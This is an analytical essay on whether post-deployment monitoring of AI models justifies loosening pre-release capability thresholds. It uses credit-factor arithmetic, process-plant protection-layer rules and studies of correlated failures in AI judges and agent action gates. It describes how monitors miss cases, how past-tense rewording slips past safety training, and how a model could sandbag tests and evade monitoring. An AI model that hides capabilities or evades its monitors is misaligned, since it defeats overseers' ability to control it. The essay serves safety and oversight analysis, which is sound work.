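# How far monitoring after release can justify a looser AI capability limit before release

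## What it means to credit monitoring against a capability limit

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Several of the largest also set a capability limit, a level of measured ability above which they will release a model only with stronger safeguards or not at all. They set the limit below the level they consider dangerous because tests can miss abilities. After release, they monitor how people use the model and how it acts. This monitoring may prevent some of the harm from abilities the tests missed, so a company that trusts its monitoring has a reason to set the limit higher, though it is difficult to work out how much higher.

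In an invented example, a developer gives its new model a 100-point test of how well it can coach a novice through laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The biologists who advise the company put the dangerous level at 60. The company has set its limit at 50, and the model scores 55, so under its own rule the company should hold the model back or add safeguards. The company already scans conversations for signs of weapons work and suspends suspicious accounts. The product team argues that this would catch anyone who tried such work, so the rule is too strict, and asks to move the limit to 56.

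OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, makes a similar argument. One of the claims it lists as possible support for a release is that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request, monitors can still catch the user before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale". OpenAI offers that claim for models that have already crossed a threshold and need safeguards. The product team wants to use it to move the threshold, which goes further and needs more evidence.

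### What a test before release can establish

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a dangerous domain. The cheapest kind is a set of exam questions. In a more expensive kind, evaluators give two groups of novices a task drawn from a plausible attack, one with access to the model and the other with only ordinary resources, and compare how often each group succeeds. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers both kinds. It also describes a shortcut in which a developer that finds its new model consistently weaker than one it already considers safe may infer that the new one is safe too.

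A model that writes a working exploit in a test has shown that it can, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the evaluators may have asked badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can give lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Its clearest example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. The researchers behind Project Naptime then gave it a better scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and checks its work. With that scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

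An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what users could draw out of it after release. If a developer had released GPT-4 Turbo based on the 5 per cent result, the gap would have been very large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report model capabilities, the testing organisation METR found in 2024 that changing the elicitation method made far more difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version.

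These results are old for the field, but later work has not closed the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the world. Many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to measure, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and no test before release can anticipate every way of failing. One study it cites examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

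OpenAI accepts the point in its own policy, which treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of these evaluations is to put an upper bound on capability. The two positions are compatible, because a developer that refuses to release models above a limit needs an upper bound, but the test gives only a lower one. The developer therefore has to estimate the upper bound by adding to the test score a guess at how far that score falls short. That guess is the safety margin, which is the 10 points between 50 and 60 in the invented case.

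The margin also has to cover capability gains after the test. Users keep finding better prompts and tools, often within months of a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving room for such gains or putting an expiry date on the result. A model that learned from its users would make this problem worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers freeze a model before they test it, so users get the same model the evaluators tested. Continual learning would end that. If a coding assistant picked up exploitation techniques from security researchers, or learned that users who push back on refusals are usually harmless, its test results would describe it less accurately. In January 2026, the initiative did not think that continual learning at scale had arrived for frontier models.

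Barnett and Thiergart found an explicit margin, or "safety buffer", in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies. The idea was that a model would show weaker precursor skills some time before the dangerous ones, leaving time to act. They saw little reason to expect this interval to be long enough, or to exist at all, because a precursor and the dangerous skill can appear together.

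Real developers say they lean towards caution when their models come close to a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI later recalled that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold as one of two reasons for urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment. In each instance, being close to the threshold led to more protection and the threshold stayed where it was, whereas the product team in the invented case wants to move the threshold because of protection that already exists.

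### Blocking and offline monitoring

A blocking monitor checks a model's answer or action before it takes effect and can stop it. An offline monitor reviews records afterwards and raises an alarm, and then people or other software decide what to do. The distinction matters for credit because a blocking monitor prevents the dangerous acts it recognises, while an offline monitor's alarm helps only if the response comes soon enough to limit the harm.

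OpenAI's monitoring of its own research gives an idea of how long that delay lasts. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers screen most activity first, then an AI reviewer reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For the largest training runs and for internal coding traffic, the reviewer does this at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that once someone has decided to stop a research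 job, the model stops producing output within at most 35 seconds. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding to stop the job.

Those are a company's targets for internal work, and they do not show how fast it would act against a customer. A response within an hour would be fast enough to stop someone who needs months of coaching in a laboratory, but too slow to stop an agent that can copy a database in ten minutes. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction about releases that a developer can quickly reverse. It says reversibility helps mainly with risks that build up continuously, and little with sudden, severe harm that gives no warning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks only capabilities whose harms are immediate or cannot be remedied once they occur. Monitoring deserves credit against such harms only if the developer responds during the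 preparations, before the harm occurs.

Offline review can cover a whole history, where a blocking check may see only one message, and it can use far more computing power on the few cases that look odd. A blocking monitor has to be quick, and each false alarm interrupts a legitimate user, which pushes its designers to let doubtful cases through. A company that moves from blocking to offline monitoring will therefore often detect more misuse, but later.

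### The credit factor

Credit is the amount by which assessors lower their estimate of a risk because a safeguard exists. The term comes from the safety analysis of industrial plants. We can calculate the credit for monitoring with a short derivation.

Take all the dangerous cases, meaning attempts at misuse, or acts by the model itself, that would end in harm if nobody stepped in. Monitoring averts a case only if three things happen in order. The case must pass through a channel that the monitor covers, and *c*, for coverage, is the share of cases that do. The monitor must then flag it, and *d* is the share it flags among those it covers. Finally the response must come before the harm, and *r* is the share of flagged cases in which it does. Monitoring averts the share *c* × *d* × *r*, and the rest get through. If expected harm without monitoring is *H*, expected harm with it is *H* × (1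 − *cdr*). The credit factor is the first divided by the second:

credit factor = 1 / (1 − *c* × *d* × *r*)

A factor of 2 means that monitoring halves the expected harm. The three shares can be multiplied even if the events are not independent, because each is a share of only the cases that passed the previous step. If some cases are more harmful than others, *c*, *d* and *r* have to be shares of harm rather than shares of cases. A monitor that catches 99 petty frauds and misses one epidemic has a detection rate of 99 per cent by count and close to zero by harm. The formula also leaves out people who never try because they expect to be monitored, and counting them would raise the factor. It also leaves out people who switch to an unmonitored channel. They belong in *c*, but a company that measures coverage as a share of ordinary traffic will overlook them.

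Since *d* and *r* cannot exceed 1, the product *cdr* cannot exceed *c*, so the credit factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *c*). A company whose monitors cover 90 per cent of dangerous use can claim at most a tenfold reduction, however good its classifiers are. At 50 per cent coverage, the limit is a twofold reduction.

With open weights, where anyone can download the model and run it privately, the developer's monitoring covers nothing, so the factor is 1 and monitoring earns no credit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers test elicitation before release whenever they will have no control afterwards. It assigns more duties to providers who serve a model through their own systems, because they can observe what users draw out of it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also run it privately, and Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that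 experts thought determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. Even for a well-guarded model, coverage has gaps. OpenAI claims in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) to monitor its frontier models across "most" internal and external settings, and the factor depends heavily on which settings are left out.

### From a factor to points on a test

If the model that scored 55 has a *c* of 0.9, a *d* of 0.9 and an *r* of 0.8 (again, invented numbers), monitoring averts 0.648 of the expected harm. The credit factor is then 1 / 0.352, or about 2.8.

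To use this credit to raise the limit, the company needs to know how expected harm increases with test score. Suppose expected harm doubles with every 4 points. Raising the limit by *x* points multiplies the harm at the limit by 2^(*x*/4), and monitoring divides it by the credit factor *F*. The two effects cancel when 2^(*x*/4) = *F*, so the limit can rise by *x* = 4 × log₂ *F* points. A factor of 2.8 allows an increase of about 6 points. The company raises the limit from 50 to 56, as the product team asked, and releases the model.

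| Invented case | *c* | *d* | *r* | Harm averted | Credit factor | Relaxation (points) | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 6 | 56 |
| Detection on cases the evaluation missed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 29% | 1.4 | 2 | 52 |
| Perfect detection and response | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10 | 13 | 63 |
| Open weights | 0 | – | – | 0% | 1 | 0 | 50 |

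The exchange rate between benchmark points and harm is the least certain number in the calculation. If harm doubled with every 2 points, the same monitoring would justify raising the limit by only 3 points, and the model would not be released. The Frontier Model Forum reports no established consensus on how to quantify risk from even the most realistic attack simulations, so companies have no standard rate to use. There is also little reason to expect the rate to be constant. The product team wants to apply it near a threshold, where the forum warns that inferences from benchmark scores become less reliable and a small gain in score may correspond to a meaningful step towards danger.

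In the row for perfect detection, the limit is 63, which is above the level that the company's own biologists consider dangerous. The company would have used up its whole allowance for error and would be releasing a model that scores as dangerous on its own test, relying on monitoring to contain it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a separate stage of assessment for models over a threshold, in which developers test their safeguards singly and in combination and judge the remaining risk.

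### Detection among the cases the evaluation missed

The table's second row lowers only the detection rate, from 0.9 to 0.4. As a result, the factor drops to about 1.4, the relaxation to about 2 points and the new limit to 52. The model, at 55, is over this limit and cannot be released.

The lower figure is the right one if it describes how the monitor performs on cases the evaluation missed. The margin exists in case the test score is wrong. If the score is right, the model cannot give a novice much help with a pathogen, so monitoring has little harm of that kind to prevent. If it is wrong, the harm comes from users who have found a way to get more out of the model than the evaluators did. A monitor can replace part of the margin only to the extent that it catches those users, however well it catches others.

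A monitor can have a high average detection rate but a low rate on the cases the evaluation missed. Suppose those make up one dangerous case in ten, and the monitor's detection rate is 0.4 on them and just under 0.96 on the rest. Its average is then 0.9. The company would report that average in good faith but would set the wrong limit if it relied on it. Under these assumptions, the company would need a detection rate of about 0.8 on the missed cases to release a model that scored 55. Coverage and response should also be estimated separately for these cases, since users with unusual tools may also use unusual channels, and staff may take longer over an alarm they do not understand.

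The rate may well be low. The same company usually decides which misuses to test for and which to watch for, so a threat that nobody imagined will be missing from both lists. Wording that gets a model to use a capability can also hide that use from a monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training, and a monitor built around requests in the present tense might miss it too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators tend to test models one at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the details of execution. If the two models come from different providers, each provider could monitor only part of the plan.

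When the model itself misbehaves, failures of the test and the monitor are even more closely linked, because a single ability can defeat both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a loss-of-control tier for models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods and can find and exploit gaps in monitoring. If such a model recognised a test and held back, its low score would result from the same skill that later hid it from the monitor.

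The detection rate need not be 0.4 in every case, because evaluations also miss capabilities for reasons unrelated to concealment. The evaluators of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, lacked a good scaffold. If a user had one, any monitor that looked for exploits could still have seen the user writing them. A monitor that reads outputs may recognise a dangerous protocol however the request is worded. It also has the user's history, which no evaluator had. For failures of this sort, the detection rate could be close to the average.

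A developer therefore has to measure the rate at which the monitor flags missed cases, but it has almost no such cases before release. It could ask one team to find new ways of drawing out the capability, keep those methods from the people who build the monitor, and count how many the monitor flags. That result would still come from a laboratory, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components of the real deployment.

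Evidence about a model's risks improves after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after deployment as a comparison of real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. This comparison can show where the tests went wrong. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI takes a random 5 per cent of the activity that its first classifiers pass as harmless and reviews it more closely to find what they missed. This sampling is more useful for measuring misses than for stopping them. If the classifiers passed ten dangerous cases, the sample would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The estimate also arrives after the company has set the limit, which is a reason to give monitoring a small credit at release and a larger one later if the sample supports it.

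OpenAI describes its defences as layers, so that if one fails, others help prevent harm. An assessment gives monitoring too much credit when it assumes these layers are more independent than they are. Layers overlap when they catch the same easy cases, so the second adds much less than its own detection rate suggests. Double counting lets one protection lower the risk estimate twice. For example, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting a danger threshold at attack code that standard security software would probably miss. A developer that did so could not then claim credit for the same software's alarms. The test and the monitor can also share blind spots, such as a threat that nobody at the company had thought of.

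## Process-plant and software rules for counting layers of protection

A fuel tank may have several safeguards against overflowing, and chemical engineers have to decide how much each one lowers the risk beyond what the others already do. They usually do this with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains how to apply the method to petrol tanks. Industry and regulators in Britain wrote it after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and the vapour exploded.

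The analyst takes one chain of events at a time, starting with an initiating event such as a level gauge that sticks while petrol is flowing into the tank. The analyst estimates how many times a year that event will happen, lists the protection layers that could stop the overflow, and estimates the probability that each would fail when needed. Multiplying the frequency by those probabilities gives the expected number of overflows a year. To estimate deaths, the analyst also multiplies by the chances that the vapour ignites and that people are nearby. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the site needs another layer or a more reliable one.

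Suppose the gauge sticks once every 10 years, an operator fails to act on a high-level alarm one time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Engineers say the alarm has a risk reduction factor of 10 and the shutdown has one of 100. The risk reduction factor is the same quantity as the credit factor for monitoring. Multiplying the two factors is correct only if the layers fail independently.

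### What counts as a layer

Under the guidance, a safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer can prevent the accident without help from any other layer. It needs a way to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act in time. A high-level alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the operator who hears it, any radio link the operator needs, and the valve the operator closes.

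An independent layer shares no component with the initiating event or with another layer. If two safeguards rely on the same sensor, operator or valve, the analyst treats them as one layer. When an operator causes the problem by forgetting to stop a transfer, the most cautious approach is to give no credit for the same operator responding correctly to the alarm that follows. The analyst counts reminders that operators set themselves for the end of a transfer as part of the operator's reliability, not as an extra layer.

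A layer is auditable if the site can keep checking it, through functional tests of the equipment and exercises for the staff. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a presentation to American chemical engineers, analysts normally confirm effectiveness and independence during the LOPA but often leave auditability until someone has to do the audit.

The consultancy Primatech points out that the same safeguard may be an independent layer in one scenario but not in another. For example, an alarm that reads the tank gauge can help when someone sends petrol to the wrong tank, but not when the gauge has stuck.

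Each layer counts only once because the calculation treats every factor as additional protection. Analysts can also double count earlier, when they estimate the initiating frequency. If an operator fills a tank 100 times a year and makes a serious error one time in 1,000, the initiating frequency is 0.1 a year. The analyst must not lower that figure to reflect that filling takes up only part of the year, because the number of fills already accounts for it.

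Analysts have often been less careful. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies in detail for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It found that some analysts handled dependencies between initiating events and layers inconsistently. Some also split an initiating event into several smaller errors, gave each a probability and assumed that the errors were independent, which could have made the estimated frequency unrealistically low. Only one study tested how changing an input affected its result, and it varied a single input.

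### An alarm and a shutdown that share a sensor

In the first calculation, the alarm and the shutdown each had their own sensor. Suppose the site instead connects both to a single level sensor, separate from the tank gauge, and that this sensor is stuck one time in 200. The alarm still fails 10 per cent of the time and the shutdown 1 per cent. But half of the shutdown's failures now come from the sensor, and the alarm fails in all of those cases too.

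Both layers fail if the shared sensor is stuck, which has a probability of 0.005, or if the sensor works but the rest of each layer fails separately, which has a probability of about 0.0005. The total is about 0.0055, compared with 0.001 for separate sensors. The tank overflows about once in 1,800 years, and an analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would understate the risk more than fivefold.

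Under the simple rule, the analyst counts only the shutdown and estimates one overflow in 1,000 years. That is too pessimistic here, because the operator could still respond if the shutdown valve jammed. The guidance allows a more detailed analysis that would correct some of this pessimism, but the simple rule can be applied without knowing how often the sensor sticks.

If the site connected both layers to the tank gauge, neither would respond when the gauge stuck, and the tank would overflow once every ten years, as if it had no safeguards. The guidance therefore gives no credit for an alarm that depends on the gauge whose failure started the event. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes a similar clause from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. The clause bars a shutdown system from using a control-system device whose failure could both create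 the danger and disable the shutdown, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

### The cap on ordinary control systems

A plant's basic process control system consists of the sensors, controllers, valves and people that keep levels normal from day to day. An analyst may sometimes count it as a protection layer, for example when the problem began with someone sending petrol to the wrong tank, but can then credit it with a risk reduction factor of no more than 10.

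The analyst must also assume that the control system itself fails dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years, even if the site's records look better. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains that engineers may make small changes to an ordinary control system without the checks that IEC 61511 requires for a dedicated safety system, so a good record may describe a system that the site has since changed. To claim more than a factor of 10, the site has to design and manage the system to IEC 61511.

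The guidance also allows credit for no more than two functions of the same control system, or for one if a failure of that system started the event. Each function needs its own sensor and its own valve or pump. Some operating companies never credit more than one function that runs through the same controller.

### The beta-factor model

In a common-cause failure, a single fault or circumstance disables several layers at once. An engineer can find a shared sensor on a wiring diagram, but other shared causes are harder to list. For example, a technician may miscalibrate two sensors on the same morning, or both sensors may come from the same bad batch. IEC 61511 requires designers to assess such failures qualitatively or quantitatively, and the beta-factor model is a simple quantitative method.

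The model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable the other channel as well. If each channel fails with probability *q*, then

chance that both fail = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

For two channels that each fail 1 time in 100, with β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108. They fail together about 1.1 times in 1,000, compared with 1 time in 10,000 if they were independent. The second channel therefore cuts failures about ninefold rather than a hundredfold. Even with more reliable channels, it could not cut them by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 10 here. A third channel of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the shared causes would still disable all three about 1 time in 1,000.

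### Programs that different people write

Redundancy works well for hardware because separate parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, where failures come from design mistakes. In a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, Ed Marszal warns plant engineers that a hot standby (a second controller ready to take over) is not redundancy. If the standby runs the same program, it will repeat the first controller's mistakes.

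In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a way round this called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This gives very high reliability if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran every version on one million inputs. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.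 The actual number was 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with its recent replication.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

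In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They had kept the acceptance test small so that it would not remove the faults they wanted to study. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. Their critics had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group tested this with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the critics' own, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

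The reply is persuasive on the narrow claim that the assumption of independence failed for these programs. Knight and Leveson did not claim that voting was useless, and in their own data groups of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. By a rough calculation, groups of three independent versions would have failed on about 1.5. Years later, Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still described the issue as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

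More testing may not settle such disputes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in extremely reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as programmers.

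### The replication with AI coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote programs from the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs ran without error on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

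The excess is smaller than in 1986, but some programs matched more closely than the pooled figure shows. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, fewer than three joint failures would be expected, but there were 419. Shape of Code calculates slightly different figures for each language and finds the same pattern. Changing the supplier did not solve the problem either. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

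Much of this came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. They see this as strong evidence that the approach is useful. But much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. The other programs averaged about 173 failures per million. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once per million inputs on average.

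*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a second replication with a wider range of problems, in which Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs gave less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Neither replication has been peer reviewed, and Ron and colleagues used only one specification, but the results of both agree with those of the experiments on human programmers.

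### When some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 how programs could fail together even if their programmers never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. The same reasoning applies to any two safeguards. Let *m* be the chance that a layer misses a particular case. If two layers come from the same kind of process but have no contact with each other, the chance that both miss that case is *m*². Averaged over all cases,

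joint miss rate = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The joint miss rate is the share of cases that both layers miss. It equals the product of the two average miss rates only when every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 90 per cent of cases are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and that each layer misses 1 per cent of the easy cases and 91 per cent of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 10 per cent, of all cases. If the layers were independent, both would miss 1 per cent of cases, but here both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or 8.3 per cent. The second layer misses 83 per cent of the cases that get past the first, because nearly all of them are hard.

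Littlewood and Miller extended the model to layers built by different methods, so that each has its own hard cases. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same cases are hard for both layers. If the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be easier for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer cases than independent layers would. Suppose the second layer misses 1 per cent of the cases that are hard for the first, and 11 per cent of the others. It still misses 10 per cent on average, but only 0.19 per cent of cases now get past both layers.

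The table compares the models for two layers that each miss 10 per cent of cases. The figures are illustrative.

| How the layers fail | Joint miss rate | Conditional miss rate of the second layer | Credit factor for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Some shared causes (β = 0.1) | 1.8% | 18% | 55 |
| Same hard cases | 8.3% | 83% | 12 |
| Different hard cases | 0.19% | 1.9% | 526 |

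A developer that knew only each layer's average miss rate could not tell which row applied. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed joint miss rate by the rate that independence predicts. The result is 1 for independent layers, 8.3 for the pair with the same hard cases and 0.19 for the pair with different ones. Using layers from different suppliers does not show that their hard cases differ, because suppliers train their models on overlapping public data. Ghanem expects a different kind of check to help more, such as a program that detects memory errors by fixed rules, although it can find only the errors its rules cover.

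### Which rules apply to an evaluation and a monitor

In plant terms, the initiating event is an evaluation that understates what a model can do, followed by a user who finds the capability it missed. The monitor is the protection layer. The rule about the tank gauge applies here too, so the monitor gets no credit for a case if it depends on whatever made the evaluation wrong, such as an incomplete list of threats that the company used for both the evaluation and the monitor.

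The requirements that a layer include a timely response and be checked repeatedly also apply to AI monitoring. Repeated checks matter because developers change their models and classifiers, so old test results may not apply to the current monitor.

A developer that estimates risk from the misuse it has seen can break the rule against counting protection twice. If it counts only harm that occurred while monitoring was running, its estimate already includes the benefit of monitoring. Dividing that estimate by the credit factor would count the benefit again.

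The reason for the cap on ordinary control systems also applies to a monitor whose staff can change it without a full safety review. The cap's value of 10 is harder to transfer because it comes from process plants. It is also a maximum, and the right credit for a second layer can be much lower. In the example with shared hard cases, adding the second layer raises the credit factor only from 10 to 12.

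Other parts of plant analysis assume that failures, such as a stuck gauge, happen at random, but an attacker might wait until someone has switched off the shutdown. The plant guidance tells analysts to consider security and to control who can change the software, but a failure rate from past records cannot predict what an attacker will try. A beta factor based on past failures has the same limitation. An attacker who finds an input that defeats both layers can keep using it, so a β of 0.1 would be far too low.

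The Eckhardt–Lee average also depends on which cases arrive. If attackers work out which tenth of cases are hard and use only those, two layers with the same weaknesses miss 83 per cent of attacks rather than 8.3 per cent, and the credit factor falls from 12 to 1.2. If the layers have different weaknesses, the attackers' best choice is the tenth of cases that are hard for the first layer, and only 0.9 per cent of those get past both layers. But if attackers could keep trying, and each attempt had an independent 0.9 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give them about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer cut them off after an early alarm.

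## Two 2026 measurements of how far AI safeguards fail together

In the last example, two safeguards that each missed 10 per cent of cases had a combined credit factor of either 12 or more than 500, depending on whether they missed the same cases. Two studies from 2026 measured this overlap in working AI safeguards. In August, Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In October, Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run.

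Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation between two layers' miss rates and their joint miss rate. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the correlation is zero, the second term is zero and the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates. If both layers have the same miss rate *p*, dividing the joint miss rate by *p* gives the second layer's conditional miss rate, *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). The second layer's credit factor is 1 divided by that rate, so with a positive correlation it cannot exceed 1/ρ. For two layers that each miss 1 case in 100, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the second layer's factor from 100 to about 9. A beta factor of 0.1 had the same effect on the two plant channels.

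### Gates on agent actions

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or publish a password in one step. Developers therefore place gates between the agent and its tools. Yang tested a rule layer, which compares the text of each proposed action with 174 fixed patterns, and four AI judges, which are general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict. The judges were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

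The test set contained 1,119 actions, each labeled with the correct verdict. Yang counted misses only on the 560 that should be blocked. The judges saw each proposed action without its human-written description, because the descriptions often revealed the threat.

The Opus and Haiku judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.1 per cent, or six actions. They both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2 per cent.

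If a developer already uses the Opus judge and adds the Haiku judge, Haiku stops 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that get past Opus and misses 29. Its credit factor is therefore 59/29, or about 2, whereas its average miss rate of 10.5 per cent would have suggested about 9.5. The correlation between the two judges' misses is about 0.43. If that correlation stayed the same, it would limit the factor to 2.3 even if both judges became much more accurate.

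The rule layer was less accurate than either judge and missed 75 dangerous actions. But it missed only 7 of the 59 that Opus missed, so adding it to Opus cut the number of missed actions by a factor of about 8, slightly more than the 7.5 expected if the two failed independently. It missed 9 of the 59 that Haiku missed, a reduction by a factor of about 6.6.

Because these counts are small, the factor of 8 is imprecise. By a rough calculation, 7 shared misses out of 59 are compatible with a factor between about 4 and 20, and 29 out of 59 with a factor between 1.6 and 2.8. The ranges don't overlap, so the rule layer is clearly the better addition on this test set.

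Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Yang later added one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another. Other researchers have found similar overlap when AI models vote on an answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5 per cent of the items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

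*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make errors that overlap more. Better judges may still miss less in total, but adding a second judge may help less than its accuracy alone suggests.

### Crediting an alert that goes to a person

Each layer in Yang's study could also return the verdict "review", which sends the action to a person. The GPT-5.5 judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions this way, the other judges 2 to 17 each, and the rule layer 3. In the figures above, every escalation counts as a catch. Yang repeated the whole analysis with escalations counted as misses, and five conclusions changed.

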